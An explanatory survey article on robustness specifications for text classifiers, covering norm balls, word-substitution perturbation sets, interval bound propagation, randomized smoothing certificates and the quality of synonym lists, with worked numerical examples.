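# Robustness specifications for text, source code and structured data

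## What a robustness specification says, and what distance measures miss

A machine learning model is robust if it keeps its answer when its input changes in ways that should not matter. A robustness specification makes this property exact. It uses a list or a formula to define the perturbation set, which contains all the changed versions of an input for which the model's answer must stay the same. Engineers use these specifications to test classifiers, and researchers in formal verification, the study of how to prove programs correct, try to prove that models meet them. For photographs, the perturbation set is usually every image within a small numerical distance of the original. Nobody has an equally simple definition for a sentence, a program, a spreadsheet or a file.

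The classical aim of verification is to prove functional correctness, meaning that a program computes the mathematical function it is meant to compute. Alan Turing gave such a proof for a factorial routine in 1949, as Albarghouthi recounts in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021). A network that recognizes cats can't be verified this way, because nobody can write down which arrays of pixels show a cat. Bollig remarks in *Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) that anyone who could would probably not need the network. Robustness is one of the properties of a classifier that people can write down, which largely explains why they have studied it so much.

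### Preconditions and postconditions

Albarghouthi's textbook puts every property of a network into one form:

{ precondition } r ← f(x) { postcondition }

Here f is the network, which takes a list of numbers x and returns a list of numbers r, usually one score for each possible class. The precondition restricts x and the postcondition restricts r. The line means that whenever x meets the precondition, r meets the postcondition. An x that meets the precondition but produces an r that breaks the postcondition is a counterexample, and one counterexample refutes the specification. The notation comes from Hoare logic, a 1969 system for reasoning about ordinary programs, and *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (2026) still gives it as the usual form for properties of networks. Each problem in the field's annual contest also consists of a network, a time limit,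 and a precondition and postcondition that the competing tools try to prove or refute (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026).

The textbook introduces robustness through informal examples. If a network classifies an image as a dog, it should do the same for any slightly brighter or darker version. For a favourable film review, the network should still predict positive sentiment when some words are replaced by synonyms, so "This movie is delightful" and "This movie is enjoyable" should receive the same label. For a malicious program, the network should also classify any equivalent and syntactically similar program as malware, because an attacker might try to evade detection by adding code that doesn't change how the malware runs.

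These sentences look alike, but only the one about the image turns into mathematics almost by itself. Suppose c is a greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels, hence a list of 784 numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The specification becomes

{ |x − c| ≤ 0.1 } r₁ ← f(x), r₂ ← f(c) { class(r₁) = class(r₂) }

where the inequality applies pixel by pixel and "class" picks the class with the highest score. Apart from the figure 0.1 there is nothing left to decide. The review is harder. The book's formula for it allows x to differ from c at one position, where a word from a thesaurus T may replace the original word. Everything now hangs on T, which somebody has to supply. The malware example stays in words. To formalize it, somebody would have to define "equivalent" and "syntactically similar", and no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether the two are equivalent.

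In the closing chapter, Albarghouthi calls the search for such properties one of the hardest and least discussed problems in verification. Much of the literature relies on norms, the standard measures of numerical distance, but these "don't make much sense" for natural language, source code or other structured data. In an earlier chapter, Albarghouthi agrees with those who hold that specification is harder than verification.

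*The CAISAR Platform* (2025), which presents a specification language, found that research still concentrated on a narrow class of properties, above all robustness near a given input. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes robustness within a fixed numerical distance as the most widely studied property. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues class it as a "geometric" property, one that does not depend on what the data mean. The notation has improved. Cordeiro and colleagues complained that in VNN-LIB, the standard file format for specifications, a one-line robustness property took a couple of thousand lines, and a file could refer to only one network. Version 2.0, which Ladner and colleagues report in use at the 2026 competition, has a formal grammar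 and accepts several networks and nonlinear operations. This helps a person who already knows which inputs belong in the precondition, but it does not help them work out which words are synonyms.

### Norm balls, on pixels and on words

A norm assigns a length to a list of numbers, and the distance between two lists is the length of their difference. The norm ball of radius ε around an input c is the set of all x with ‖x − c‖ ≤ ε. The literature mostly uses two norms, ℓ∞ and ℓ2. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest absolute difference at any single position. The ℓ2 distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The points (1, 2) and (2, 4) differ by 1 in the first position and 2 in the second, so their ℓ∞ distance is 2 and their ℓ2 distance is √5, about 2.24.

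The idea works well for pixels. Around a picture of a handwritten 7, the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.2 contains exactly those pictures in which no pixel is brighter or darker than the original by more than 0.2. These include slightly faded and grainy copies, which people still read as a 7. Pixel values measure brightness, so a small change in the value is a small change in what the eye sees.

Even so, the choice of norm matters. Adding a single white dot to a black background changes one pixel from 0 to 1, which is an ℓ∞ distance of 1. The ℓ∞ ball of that radius contains every picture, including, as Albarghouthi points out, the all-black and all-white ones. The dot's ℓ2 distance is also 1, but the ℓ2 ball of radius 1 lets only a few pixels change by a large amount, so it suits this kind of damage much better.

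The same approach fails for words. Language software typically begins by replacing each word with its number in a vocabulary list, and the order of that list is arbitrary. Suppose the list is alphabetical, with "delightful" at 5,000, "delinquent" at 5,001 and "enjoyable" at 6,200. A ball of radius 1 around "This movie is delightful" then contains "This movie is delinquent". Including "enjoyable" requires a radius of 1,200, but that ball also contains "disappointing", "dreadful" and "dull". Changing the radius doesn't help, because distance on this list depends only on spelling.

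Modern models reduce this problem by representing each word as an embedding, a vector of numbers learned from text, so that words used in similar ways get similar vectors. But words used in similar ways can differ in meaning. *The King is Naked* (La Malfa and Kwiatkowska, 2021) notes that "good" and "bad" often lie close together because they appear in the same contexts. A ball in this vector space also contains infinitely many points that match no word, and therefore no sentence.

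Better vectors would not fix the norm ball's failure on their other example. "The movie was good" and "the movie was not good" differ by one short word but express opposite judgements. A norm cannot compare them directly, because one has four words and the other five, so the shorter sentence is usually padded with a blank. The padded sentence then differs from the negated one in two positions, the fourth and the fifth. Adding "honestly" to the front of the original instead moves every word one place to the right, so all five positions differ. By this measure, the harmless insertion is further from the original than the one that reverses the verdict. Counting inserted words is fairer, but it gives a distance of 1 in both cases and so cannot tell them apart.

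Negation is the most familiar example of a small edit that changes the correct answer, but there are others. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) changed "once" to "before" in a sentence about an astronaut's career. This swapped the order of two events, which the model had to report. They let experts judge which texts count as close to each other. Conversely, La Malfa and Kwiatkowska offer "an enjoyable thriller" as a harmless variant of "the movie was good", although the two phrases have no word in common.

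### The ideal set and the two ways of missing it

All these examples compare a distance with the right answer. The literature calls the source of right answers the oracle. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska define it as an idealized judge that solves the task correctly for every input to which the task applies and rejects all others. An oracle for the sentiment of film reviews labels "the movie was good" positive and its negation negative, and rejects a recipe for mushroom risotto. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) uses the same device for images, with a "garbage class" for pictures that nobody could label. No one has an oracle, so experiments use a panel of people instead.

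With an oracle it is easy to say what a perturbation set S(x) around an input x ought to be:

S(x) ⊆ { x′ : oracle(x′) = oracle(x) }, with S(x) as large as possible.

A set is over-inclusive if it breaks the first condition by containing an input with a different right answer, and under-inclusive if it leaves out inputs with the same right answer. One set can have both faults. For a review that says "dreadful", the ball of radius 1 on the alphabetical list excludes "awful" and may well include an unrelated word that changes the right answer. Inputs that the oracle rejects, such as gibberish, fall between these cases. Requiring a constant answer on them doesn't force a mistake, but it can make a specification fail for reasons unrelated to the task.

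The whole right-hand side is not a practical specification, because anyone who could compute it would already have solved the task. Tramèr and colleagues prove a version of this for distances. A distance is aligned with the oracle if every input is closer to all inputs with the same right answer than to any input with a different one. Given an aligned distance and one labelled example of each class, a program can label every new input correctly by finding the nearest example. Building an aligned distance is therefore as hard as building a perfect classifier.

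The distances that people can compute are misaligned, so no radius is right for every input. Let x₂ be the nearest input to x with a different right answer, and suppose that some x₁ with the same right answer as x is further away. No radius can then include x₁ without also including x₂. In the film review example, if distance is the least number of words to insert, delete or replace, "the movie was not good" is at distance 1 from the original and "an enjoyable thriller" is at distance 4. This result applies to sets defined by a distance and a radius, but not necessarily to sets built in other ways. *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019), which found no consensus on what robustness is, gives a general definition with separate conditions for which changed inputs are admissible and how far they may be from the original.

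Over-inclusion is the more visible problem. If the set around "the movie was good" also contains its negation, the specification requires the answer "positive" for both, so a network can satisfy it only by misclassifying the negated sentence. A certificate, meaning a proof or statistical guarantee that the answer is constant over the set, would then guarantee that the network gets one of the two sentences wrong.

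Tramèr and colleagues measured the effect on handwritten digits. They took a published network with a proof of at least 87% accuracy under every change within ℓ∞ distance 0.4. They then automatically altered 100 test digits within that distance and asked people to label the results. The network kept the original label on 96% of the altered pictures, as expected from the proof, but agreed with people on 63%. On pictures that one of the researchers had edited by hand, agreement fell to 12%. The proof was correct, but the distance it covered included pictures that people read as other digits. Training for robustness appears to have made the problem worse. Among the automatically altered pictures at this distance that changed people's labels, an ordinary undefended network agreed with people on 51%, and one of the most robust models on 8%. The researchers chose small grey digits because no other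 image task then had models robust over such large distances. But the same problem can arise whenever the allowed changes include inputs with different right answers, and in text, changing one word can change the right answer.

Under-inclusion, where a specification leaves out inputs that should get the same label, is harder to notice. Suppose a classifier is certified on "the movie was good" for every replacement of individual words by synonyms. The certificate covers "the film was nice" but gives no assurance about "an enjoyable thriller". This matters a great deal against an adversary, because an attacker can choose a malware rewrite outside the certified set.

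It also makes published scores hard to compare. The usual score is certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that have a certificate. Shrinking the set can raise this score, and if the set contains only the original input, certified accuracy equals ordinary accuracy. A score of 80% over a narrow set may therefore be a weaker result than 60% over a broad one.

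### Three ways to check a specification

Testing is the simplest way to check a model against a specification. A tester generates members of the perturbation set, runs the model on each and looks for a changed answer. This needs no labelled data, since the tester only compares the model's answers with one another. Software engineers call the approach metamorphic testing. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), which introduced a widely known checklist method for language models, calls such checks invariance tests and also describes directional tests, in which the answer should change in a stated way. A failed test is a real counterexample if the variant's correct answer is still the same as the original's. To filter out variants whose correct answer has changed, Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, use a second model to score how strongly the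 old and new sentences entail each other. One of their examples changes "It provides a fresh perspective" to "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective". The pair scores 0.65, not far below the 0.74 for softening "superb" to "good" in another review, although most readers would call the new sentence a complaint. Even when the variants are valid, passed tests prove little. Gardner and colleagues say that their own test sets can show that a model is wrong near an input but cannot confirm that it is right.

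Bound propagation covers the whole set at once. It replaces each input number with a range wide enough for every member of the set, then works through the network layer by layer, computing ranges that contain every value that can occur there. If one input lies between 5 and 10 and another between 20 and 30, then three times the first plus twice the second lies between 55 and 90. If the lowest possible score of the right class exceeds the highest possible score of every other class, the answer is the same for the whole set and the specification holds. If the ranges overlap, the result is inconclusive, because the ranges usually contain values that no actual input produces. For text, the ranges must contain the vectors of all permitted words, and they also include much of the space between those vectors. α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the 2026 competition in the report by Ladner and colleagues,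 combines bound propagation with a search that splits undecided cases into smaller ones. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) still describes networks of more than a few million neurons as a challenge for verification in practice.

Randomized smoothing uses only the network's outputs, so it doesn't need to analyze the network's internals. It builds a new classifier that makes many randomly changed copies of the input, for instance by deleting words or adding noise to pixels, runs the original network on each copy and returns the majority answer. Two slightly different inputs produce largely the same random copies, so their votes must be similar. If an edit of a certain size can shift at most 20% of the votes and the winning class has 90%, that class keeps at least 70% after any such edit, and the answer doesn't change. Because the program estimates the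 vote from a sample, the certificate holds at a stated confidence, such as 99.9%. It applies to the voting classifier, not the original network. The method works for networks of any size, provided there is enough computing power to run them many times for each answer. The type of random change determines which perturbation sets the method can handle. Adding noise to pixels gives guarantees over norm balls, and randomly deleting words or characters gives guarantees over a number of edits.

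## Sets of allowed word replacements

The formula for film reviews left one thing open: the thesaurus. The most direct way to supply it is to write down, for every word in a text, a list of permitted replacements, and to require the same answer whichever of them an attacker picks. The standard version comes from Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*. Let x be a text of L words and let S(x,i) be the list for position i, which always includes the original word xᵢ. The perturbation set is

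B(x) = { x̃ : x̃ᵢ ∈ S(x,i) for every i from 1 to L }

The attacker may change every word at once, but may not add, drop or reorder words. The size of the set is the product of the lengths of the lists. A sentence of 20 words with five options at each position, counting the original word, has 5²⁰ variants, or about 9.5 × 10¹³. A computer that classified a thousand of them per second would need roughly 3,000 years. On IMDB, a collection of film reviews that is a standard test of sentiment classifiers, Jia and colleagues counted a median of 10³¹ variants per review and a maximum of 10²⁷¹. Running the model on every variant is infeasible for sets this large, so a guarantee has to come from bound propagation or randomized smoothing.

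### Where the lists come from

Jia and colleagues adapted their lists of allowed replacements from an attack that Alzantot and colleagues published in 2018. The lists are built from word vectors. Ordinary vectors place "good" close to "bad", so the attack used "counter-fitted" vectors, which are further adjusted to pull known synonyms together and push antonyms apart. The candidates for a word are its eight nearest neighbours in this space, excluding any beyond a maximum distance.

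A language model, which estimates how probable a stretch of text is, then removes candidates that don't fit the context, using up to six words on either side. A candidate is kept if it lowers the logarithm of the text's probability by at most 5, which for natural logarithms lets the text become about 150 times less probable. Jia and colleagues applied this filter only in testing and trained their models against the unfiltered lists.

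Alzantot's original attack could replace a word, then replace the replacement, and so drift away from the original meaning. The 2019 version prevents this by making every list depend only on the original sentence and allowing each position to change at most once. The paper also considers treating all neighbouring words as one word, so that no replacement could affect the model. Neighbours of neighbours would then also count as the same word, which put 19,122 words of a 50,000-word vocabulary into a single group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Words linked by a chain of similar words can differ in meaning, so a specification that allows such chains would require a sentiment classifier to ignore the difference between "good" and "bad".

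Another 24,389 words, almost half the vocabulary, had no neighbours. The specification is under-inclusive because it doesn't require robustness to changes in those words, a gap that the number of variants doesn't reveal. Words outside the vocabulary can't change either, so a model could be certified as robust by basing its answers on them. Jia and colleagues noticed this and deleted such words from the reviews before passing them to the model.

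### Interval bounds on a two-word review

Bound propagation needs numbers, so the lists have to become ranges. Take the review "good film", with the options "good", "great" and "decent" for the first word and "film" and "movie" for the second. Suppose that the words have these invented vectors:

- good (2, 2), great (3, 1), decent (1, 3)
- film (1, 0), movie (2, 1)

The method forms a box around each list by taking the smallest and largest value in each coordinate. For the first word, both coordinates run from 1 to 3. For the second word, the first coordinate runs from 1 to 2 and the second from 0 to 1.

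Let the network consist of one linear layer and a ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves the others alone. Write (a₁, a₂) for the vector of the first word and (b₁, b₂) for that of the second:

z = a₁ + a₂ − b₁ − b₂,  h = max(0, z)

The network answers "positive" if h is greater than 0.5. The lowest possible z combines the lower end of each added range with the upper end of each subtracted range, which gives 1 + 1 − 2 − 1 = −1. The highest uses the opposite ends, which gives 3 + 3 − 1 − 0 = 5. After the ReLU, h lies between 0 and 5. Part of that range is below 0.5, so the method cannot certify the review.

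Yet the network gets all six sentences right. The three options for the first word all have coordinates that add up to 4, so z is 3 with "film" and 1 with "movie". The value −1 came from combining "movie" with the point (1, 1), which has the first coordinate of "decent" and the second of "great" but is not the vector of any word. No word has the vector (3, 3) either, though it is also a corner of the box. A box allows each coordinate to vary independently, so when the words lie along a diagonal, most of the box is empty.

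Changing coordinates fixes this case. Each word is now described by the sum of its two numbers, followed by its first number. The options for the first word become (4, 2), (4, 3) and (4, 1), and those for the second become (1, 1) and (3, 2). In these coordinates, the same network computes z as the first word's sum minus the second word's sum. The first sum is always 4 and the second lies between 1 and 3, so z and h lie between 1 and 3, which is enough to certify the answer. The new box still contains points that match no word, such as (4, 2.5), but none of them changes the answer.

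Jia and colleagues let their networks learn such a change of coordinates by passing each word vector through an additional trained layer before computing the box. With this layer, their convolutional networks, which read a few neighbouring words at a time, reached 72.5% certified accuracy on the development data, compared with at most 52.2% when the layer was missing or the box was computed before it. Training also matters. The researchers minimized a weighted sum of the usual error and the upper bound on the worst error in the box, and grew the boxes from single points to full size during training.

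The best IMDB network had a certified accuracy of 74.2% on 1,000 test reviews. A genetic algorithm that searched the same set of replacements for mistakes reduced its accuracy to 75.0%, so at most 0.8% of the reviews were robust but uncertified. The same type of network with ordinary training had 7.9% accuracy under attack and 0.1% certified accuracy. Adding randomly altered reviews to the training data raised accuracy under attack to 35.2% but left certified accuracy at 0.3%. On SNLI, where a model must decide whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another, the best certified accuracy was 72.7%. Robust training lowered ordinary accuracy from 89% to 81% on IMDB and from 83% to 79% on SNLI.

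Some of the errors that this training targets are unambiguous. One ordinary network correctly classified a review as negative when the writer had "finally found" a worse movie, but classified it as positive when "found" was replaced with "discovered". Any reader would want a classifier to treat the two versions the same, and listing "discovered" as an allowed replacement for "found" specifies exactly that.

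Researchers still use this kind of set. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) defines it the same way, using lists of nearest neighbours and allowing changes at all positions. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) uses interval bound propagation to train small film-review classifiers of seven types, including Mamba, a recent alternative to the transformer, and to certify them even when thousands of words of neutral text accompany the review. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) instead covers the synonyms with balls around word vectors, which raises the separate problem of what the points between words represent.

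*S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) reports a "certified robust accuracy" of 90.7% for a network that sorts Yahoo questions by topic, but this figure is not a certificate. It is the share of 1,000 questions on which a search-based attack failed, and a failed attack does not prove that every attack would fail. All 1,000 came from questions that the network already classified correctly. Since it classifies only 63.3% of all test questions correctly, the figure corresponds to about 57% of the whole test set.

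### Random replacements and overlapping lists

Interval bounds widen as they pass through a deep network. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) instead uses randomized smoothing, making random copies of the input text by replacing words.

The method uses two lists for each word x. The synonym set Sₓ contains the words that an attacker may substitute for x, and it defines the specification. The other list, Pₓ, contains the words from which the classifier draws when it makes its random copies. Ye and colleagues call Pₓ the "perturbation set", which is easy to confuse with Sₓ, the set over which the answer must hold. "Sampling list" is a safer name. A badly chosen word does more harm in Sₓ, where it makes the specification wrong, than in Pₓ, where it only adds noise to the vote.

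Suppose an attacker changes "good" to "great". The classifier then draws from the sampling list of "great" instead of the one for "good". If the two lists have equal length and share most of their words, most draws are the same as before and so are the votes. The guaranteed overlap for a word x is

qₓ = the smallest value of |Pₓ ∩ Pₓ′| / |Pₓ| over all x′ in Sₓ

When the attacker may change every word, the chance that all positions draw from the shared part is at least the product of the overlaps. The share of votes for any class can therefore move by at most

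q_X = 1 − (q for word 1) × (q for word 2) × … × (q for word L)

If the attacker may change only R words, the product runs over the R words with the smallest overlaps. The classifier is certified when the correct class leads the runner-up by more than 2q_X, because the attack might lower the correct class's score by q_X and raise the runner-up's by the same amount.

For the review "good film", let "great" be the only listed synonym of "good". Let the sampling list of "good" be {good, great, fine, decent} and that of "great" be {great, good, fine, superb}. These lists share three of their four words, so their overlap is 0.75. If "film" and "movie" both draw from {film, movie}, their overlap is 1. Any permitted change can then shift the share of random copies classified as positive by at most 1 − 0.75 × 1 = 0.25. If that share starts at 90%, it stays at or above 65%, so the majority vote stays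 positive.

The product shrinks quickly. With an overlap of 0.99 at each position, 69 replaceable words push q_X just past one half, and then even a unanimous vote can't be certified. Reviews of several hundred words can still be certified because of how Ye and colleagues build the sampling lists. They link each word to its synonyms, to the synonyms of those, and so on. If the resulting group has fewer than K words, every member uses the whole group as its sampling list, so the overlap is exactly 1. In a larger group, each word samples only from the K members most similar to it. This is the same chaining that joined "good" to "bad" in the 2019 experiment, but here it reduces accuracy instead of making the specification false. On IMDB, raising K from 20 to 100 lifted certified accuracy from 65.58% to 81.16% and barely changed ordinary accuracy. At 1,000, the random copies were so garbled that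 ordinary accuracy dropped from 88% to 68%, and certified accuracy fell with it.

With K = 100, the smoothed convolutional network scored 81.16% on IMDB, against 79.74% for the method of Jia and colleagues, and 24.92% against 14.00% on Amazon reviews. Smoothing scored 87.35% on IMDB when applied to BERT, a much larger pretrained language model that interval methods could not handle. Jia and colleagues had reported 74.2% for their method in their own experiment. The 79.74% comes from the experiment of Ye and colleagues, who built their synonym sets by a different rule, admitting every word whose cosine similarity to the original is at least 0.8. (Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors; it is 1 when they agree and 0 when they are at right angles.) The two scores therefore depend on different perturbation sets as well as on the method, and other differences between the experiments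 may have contributed to the gap.

### Large language models

Recent work applies voting to large language models and changes the specification to a certified radius, the number of words that an attacker can change without changing the answer. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) first uses a language model to pick the words of the input that matter most, and discards the rest. It then makes 1,000 copies of the shortened text, replacing random words with synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups English words by sense, and from lists of words with similar vectors. A clustering program groups the copies by the similarity of their sentence vectors, and only the copies in the largest cluster count in the vote. With ChatGPT-3.5, an old model by 2026, the average radius was 1.58 on SST-2 (single sentences from film reviews), 3.51 on AG News (news items in four topics) and 1.16 on GSM8K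 (school mathematics problems). The averages for RanMASK, a simpler method that hides random words behind a placeholder, were 1.24, 2.78 and 0.80.

The formal guarantee behind these numbers covers any text that differs from the original in at most d positions, whatever the new words are. Synonyms are used to generate the random copies, but the definition of the attack does not require them. This set is far too broad because it includes changes that alter the correct answer. With d = 1, it contains both "the movie was good" and "the movie was bad", and for a mathematics problem it contains the version with 5 apples instead of 3. A larger radius is therefore not obviously an improvement.

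The proof may also have two gaps. It assumes that two texts produce identical copies whenever the random replacement covers all the words in which they differ. This is true if the program replaces each word with a placeholder, but not if it replaces each word with a synonym, because the attacker's word has different synonyms from the original word. The radius also counts changes to the shortened text, but changing one word of the original may lead the language model to keep different words, which changes the shortened text in several places.

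The third problem is the value of a constant, γ. If Δ is the chance that a random copy leaves at least one changed word visible, the vote can shift by at most γΔ, where γ bounds how often the answer differs in those copies. The safe value is γ = 1. Wang, Jin and colleagues instead set γ to the winning class's share of the vote, which is justified if the answer is independent of whether the changed words are visible. But an attacker will choose the words on which the answer depends. For example, suppose each copy of a ten-word review keeps four words and hides six. The model answers "negative" whenever "dreadful" is visible, which happens in 40% of copies, and 75% of the time otherwise. The vote for "negative" is then 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.85. The approximation gives a largest possible shift of 0.85 × 0.4 = 0.34, which leaves 0.51, so the review is certified because "negative" keeps its majority.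 But if an attacker replaces "dreadful" with a word that makes the model answer "positive" whenever it is visible, the vote for "negative" falls to 0.45, which is not a majority.

Certificates of this type can fail in practice. *CertMoE* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) issued them for three mixture-of-experts models, which route each piece of text through a few of many sub-networks. It used RanMASK and SelfDenoise, a variant in which a language model fills in the masked words before classification. Each method certified at least 86% of 100 sentences from SST-2. Three standard attacks, limited to altering the certified number of words, changed the answer on 33% to 39% of the certified sentences. The certificates allowed for an error rate of 10%, and the true rate is at least as high as these attacks found.

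Wang, Gao and colleagues blame the router, because a changed word can activate different sub-networks, so that the certified function is no longer the one in use. This explanation is hard to accept as it stands, since smoothing makes no assumptions about a model's internals and a network with a router is still one function from texts to answers. The estimated constant is a more likely cause. At the stated setting each copy keeps 80% of the words, so a single changed word appears in about 80% of the copies that vote. With the safe value of the constant, no sentence in a two-class task could receive a certificate for even one changed word, so every certificate in the experiment depended on an estimate.

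Their remedy adds a separate check that the router stays within a fixed pool of sub-networks and reports the smaller of the two radii. Violations on SST-2 fell to between 0% and 12%, while the share of sentences certified fell to between 22% and 64%. Part of the drop in violations would be expected simply because the method certifies fewer sentences and allows the attacker fewer changes to the ones it still certifies.

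### Are the listed words synonyms?

All of these guarantees are conditional on the lists. The best-known measurements of replacement words come from research on attacks, which use lists of their own:

| Used by | Words on the list |
|---|---|
| Certificates of Jia and colleagues | up to 8 nearest neighbours in counter-fitted space, within a distance limit, with a language-model filter |
| Certificates of Ye and colleagues | all words with cosine similarity of at least 0.8 in a similar space |
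| TextFooler (attack) | up to 50 nearest neighbours in counter-fitted space, with cosine similarity of at least 0.5 and a sentence-similarity filter |
| PWWS (attack) | all WordNet synonyms, in every sense of the word |

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined 4,140 news items that fooled a BERT classifier after the PWWS attack replaced 26,600 words in them. Only 20.2% of the replacements were synonyms of the original word in the sense used in the sentence. Another 75.4% were synonyms in some other sense, and most of the rest were different forms of the same word. As an example of a synonym in the wrong sense, WordNet lists "urge" for "recommend" when it means to press for something. In "I highly recommend it", the verb means to express a good opinion, so "commend" would fit but "urge" would not.

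This result does not apply to the certificates of 2019 and 2020, whose lists don't come from WordNet. Another experiment by Chiang and Lee is more relevant. For words that TextFooler had replaced, they collected the 30 nearest neighbours in the counter-fitted space, the same kind of space that supplies the certificate lists. On average, 0.22 of the 30 were synonyms in the right sense, 1.01 were synonyms in a wrong sense, 1.55 were other forms of the word and none were antonyms. The remaining 27 had no such relation to the original in WordNet. A certificate list takes at most eight neighbours, and the nearest ones are presumably the best. But even if those eight included all the synonyms in the right sense, a full list would contain only 0.22 of them on average, or about one for every five lists. The distance limit and the language-model filter shorten many lists, which should raise the proportion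 of these synonyms but can't increase their number.

Human judges also gave low ratings to the replacements that attacks choose. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) showed crowdworkers 100 replacements in context from each of four attacks on BERT. The workers rated how far they agreed that each change preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 7. TextFooler did best, with an average of 3.47 and 24% of its replacements scoring above 5 ("somewhat agree"). The share above 5 was 13% for PWWS, and 7% and 3% for two attacks that use BERT itself to propose the words.

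These ratings may not apply fully to certificates. Hauser and colleagues found that approval rose strongly with the cosine similarity of the two words, and that attacks tend to pick replacements of low similarity. Lists with a threshold of 0.8 should therefore be considerably better than TextFooler's at 0.5. But in tests by Chiang and Lee, cosine similarity separated correct synonyms almost perfectly from antonyms and very well from random words, but only a little better than chance from synonyms in the wrong sense. Raising the threshold therefore removes unrelated words but still allows pairs such as "urge" and "recommend". Sentence vectors don't help either, because swapping in antonyms lowered the similarity of whole sentences about as much as swapping in synonyms. This is a problem for CluCERT's clustering step.

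Attacks, which need only one replacement that works, select the worst words on a list. Those words also matter for certificates, because a certificate has to hold for every word on the list. The most direct evidence about certificate lists is in the appendix of Jia and colleagues' paper, which prints randomly chosen examples of what their genetic search found. In these examples, "the worst" becomes "the toughest", "bad" becomes "wicked", and "till" becomes "unless" in a sentence about being unable to wait till a film comes out on DVD. The altered reviews read like poor machine translations, but most still sound clearly favourable or unfavourable, because a long review repeats its verdict many times.

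A robustness specification needs replacements that preserve the right answer, but they don't have to be synonyms. Someone who writes "I highly urge it" still likes the film, and a news item about football is still about football when half its verbs are slightly wrong. So the finding that 75.4% of replacements have the wrong sense doesn't mean that 75.4% change the right answer. Neither Chiang and Lee nor Hauser and colleagues measured how often the right answer changes.

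Whether a word replacement is harmless depends on the task, but the lists of allowed replacements don't take the task into account. Jia and colleagues used the same procedure for film reviews and for SNLI. If a list allows "puppy" for "dog", the replacement is harmless in a film review but can change the correct answer in SNLI. The premise "a dog runs across a field" implies "a dog is outside" but not "a puppy is outside", so making the replacement in the hypothesis changes the correct label from "entailment" to "neutral". Grading is also sensitive to replacements. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) found that automatic synonym replacement in students' answers reduced a language model's reliability more than typing errors did. It examined two answers that the model had newly marked wrong and found that a replacement can alter the meaning or break the grammar. A grader is right to mark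 down such an answer, so a specification that requires the grade to stay the same is over-inclusive.

### Replacements that fail only together

Even a perfect list for each word would not make the set correct, because the set contains every combination. Consider a sentence from a review and the question whether its writer preferred the book or the film:

"The book was superb, the film decent."

Let the list for "superb" contain "good", and let the list for "decent" contain "great". Each replacement is acceptable by itself:

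- "The book was good, the film decent." The writer preferred the book.
- "The book was superb, the film great." The writer preferred the book.
- "The book was good, the film great." The writer preferred the film.

The specification is over-inclusive because it requires the same answer for all four sentences. The language-model filter does not catch this, because it tests each new word among the original neighbours, and the last sentence is fluent anyway. The problem arises because B(x) is a product, so the words allowed at one position do not depend on the choices at other positions. Texts that share a correct answer rarely form a product, because a word's effect on the answer depends on the other words.

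Hauser and colleagues estimated how the chance of preserving a text's meaning falls as more words are replaced. If a share p of single replacements preserves the meaning and the replacements are independent, a text with i replacements keeps its meaning with probability pⁱ. Weighting this by the number of words each attack typically changes, they concluded that about 4% of TextFooler's successful attacks fully preserve the meaning, as do about 1% of those by the weakest of the four attacks. They expected the true figures to be lower, since several small shifts in one sentence are more noticeable than each alone. By the same arithmetic, even with a much better list, where 95% of replacements were faultless, a text with 20 replacements would be faultless only 36% of the time.

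The definition by Ye and colleagues limits the number of changed words to a maximum R, although their experiments set R to the full length of the text. With R = 1, the problem in the example above does not arise, and it is enough for each listed replacement to be acceptable on its own. But the sentence of 20 words with five options each then has only 81 allowed versions, and 3,121 with R = 2, so the model can be run on all of them and no certificate is needed. Proof methods become necessary when many words may change together, and then the acceptability of each replacement no longer guarantees that the right answer stays the same.

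## Character edits, edit distance and user-written string transformations

A specification made of word lists can only replace one word with another, such as "film" with "movie". It can't express a missing "the", a doubled exclamation mark or a typo that turns "study" into "stuyd". Two kinds of specification cover such changes. In one, the user writes rules for the changes that should not affect the model's answer. In the other, the user sets a maximum number of edits, and the answer must stay the same for every text within that limit.

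### Rules with a limit on their use

Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2020), in *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training*, designed a small language for such rules. A rule T is a pair (φ, f). The match condition φ picks out the pieces of text to which the rule applies, and the function f lists the strings that may replace such a piece. A specification is a list of rules with a limit δ on the uses of each:

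S = {(T₁, δ₁), …, (Tₙ, δₙ)}

To produce a member of S(x), choose pieces of x that don't overlap, at most δᵢ of them for rule Tᵢ, and replace them all at once. Take the review "good film" and two rules:

- T_swap matches two different neighbouring letters in a word and reverses them.
- T_syn matches "good", which may become "great" or "fine", and "film", which may become "movie".

The specification {(T_swap, 1), (T_syn, 2)} allows one swap and two synonyms. Its set has 19 members:

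- Six have no swap: "good", "great" or "fine", followed by "film" or "movie".
- Four have a swap in the first word: "ogod film", "godo film", "ogod movie" and "godo movie".
- Nine have a swap in the second word: "good", "great" or "fine", followed by "iflm", "flim" or "fiml".

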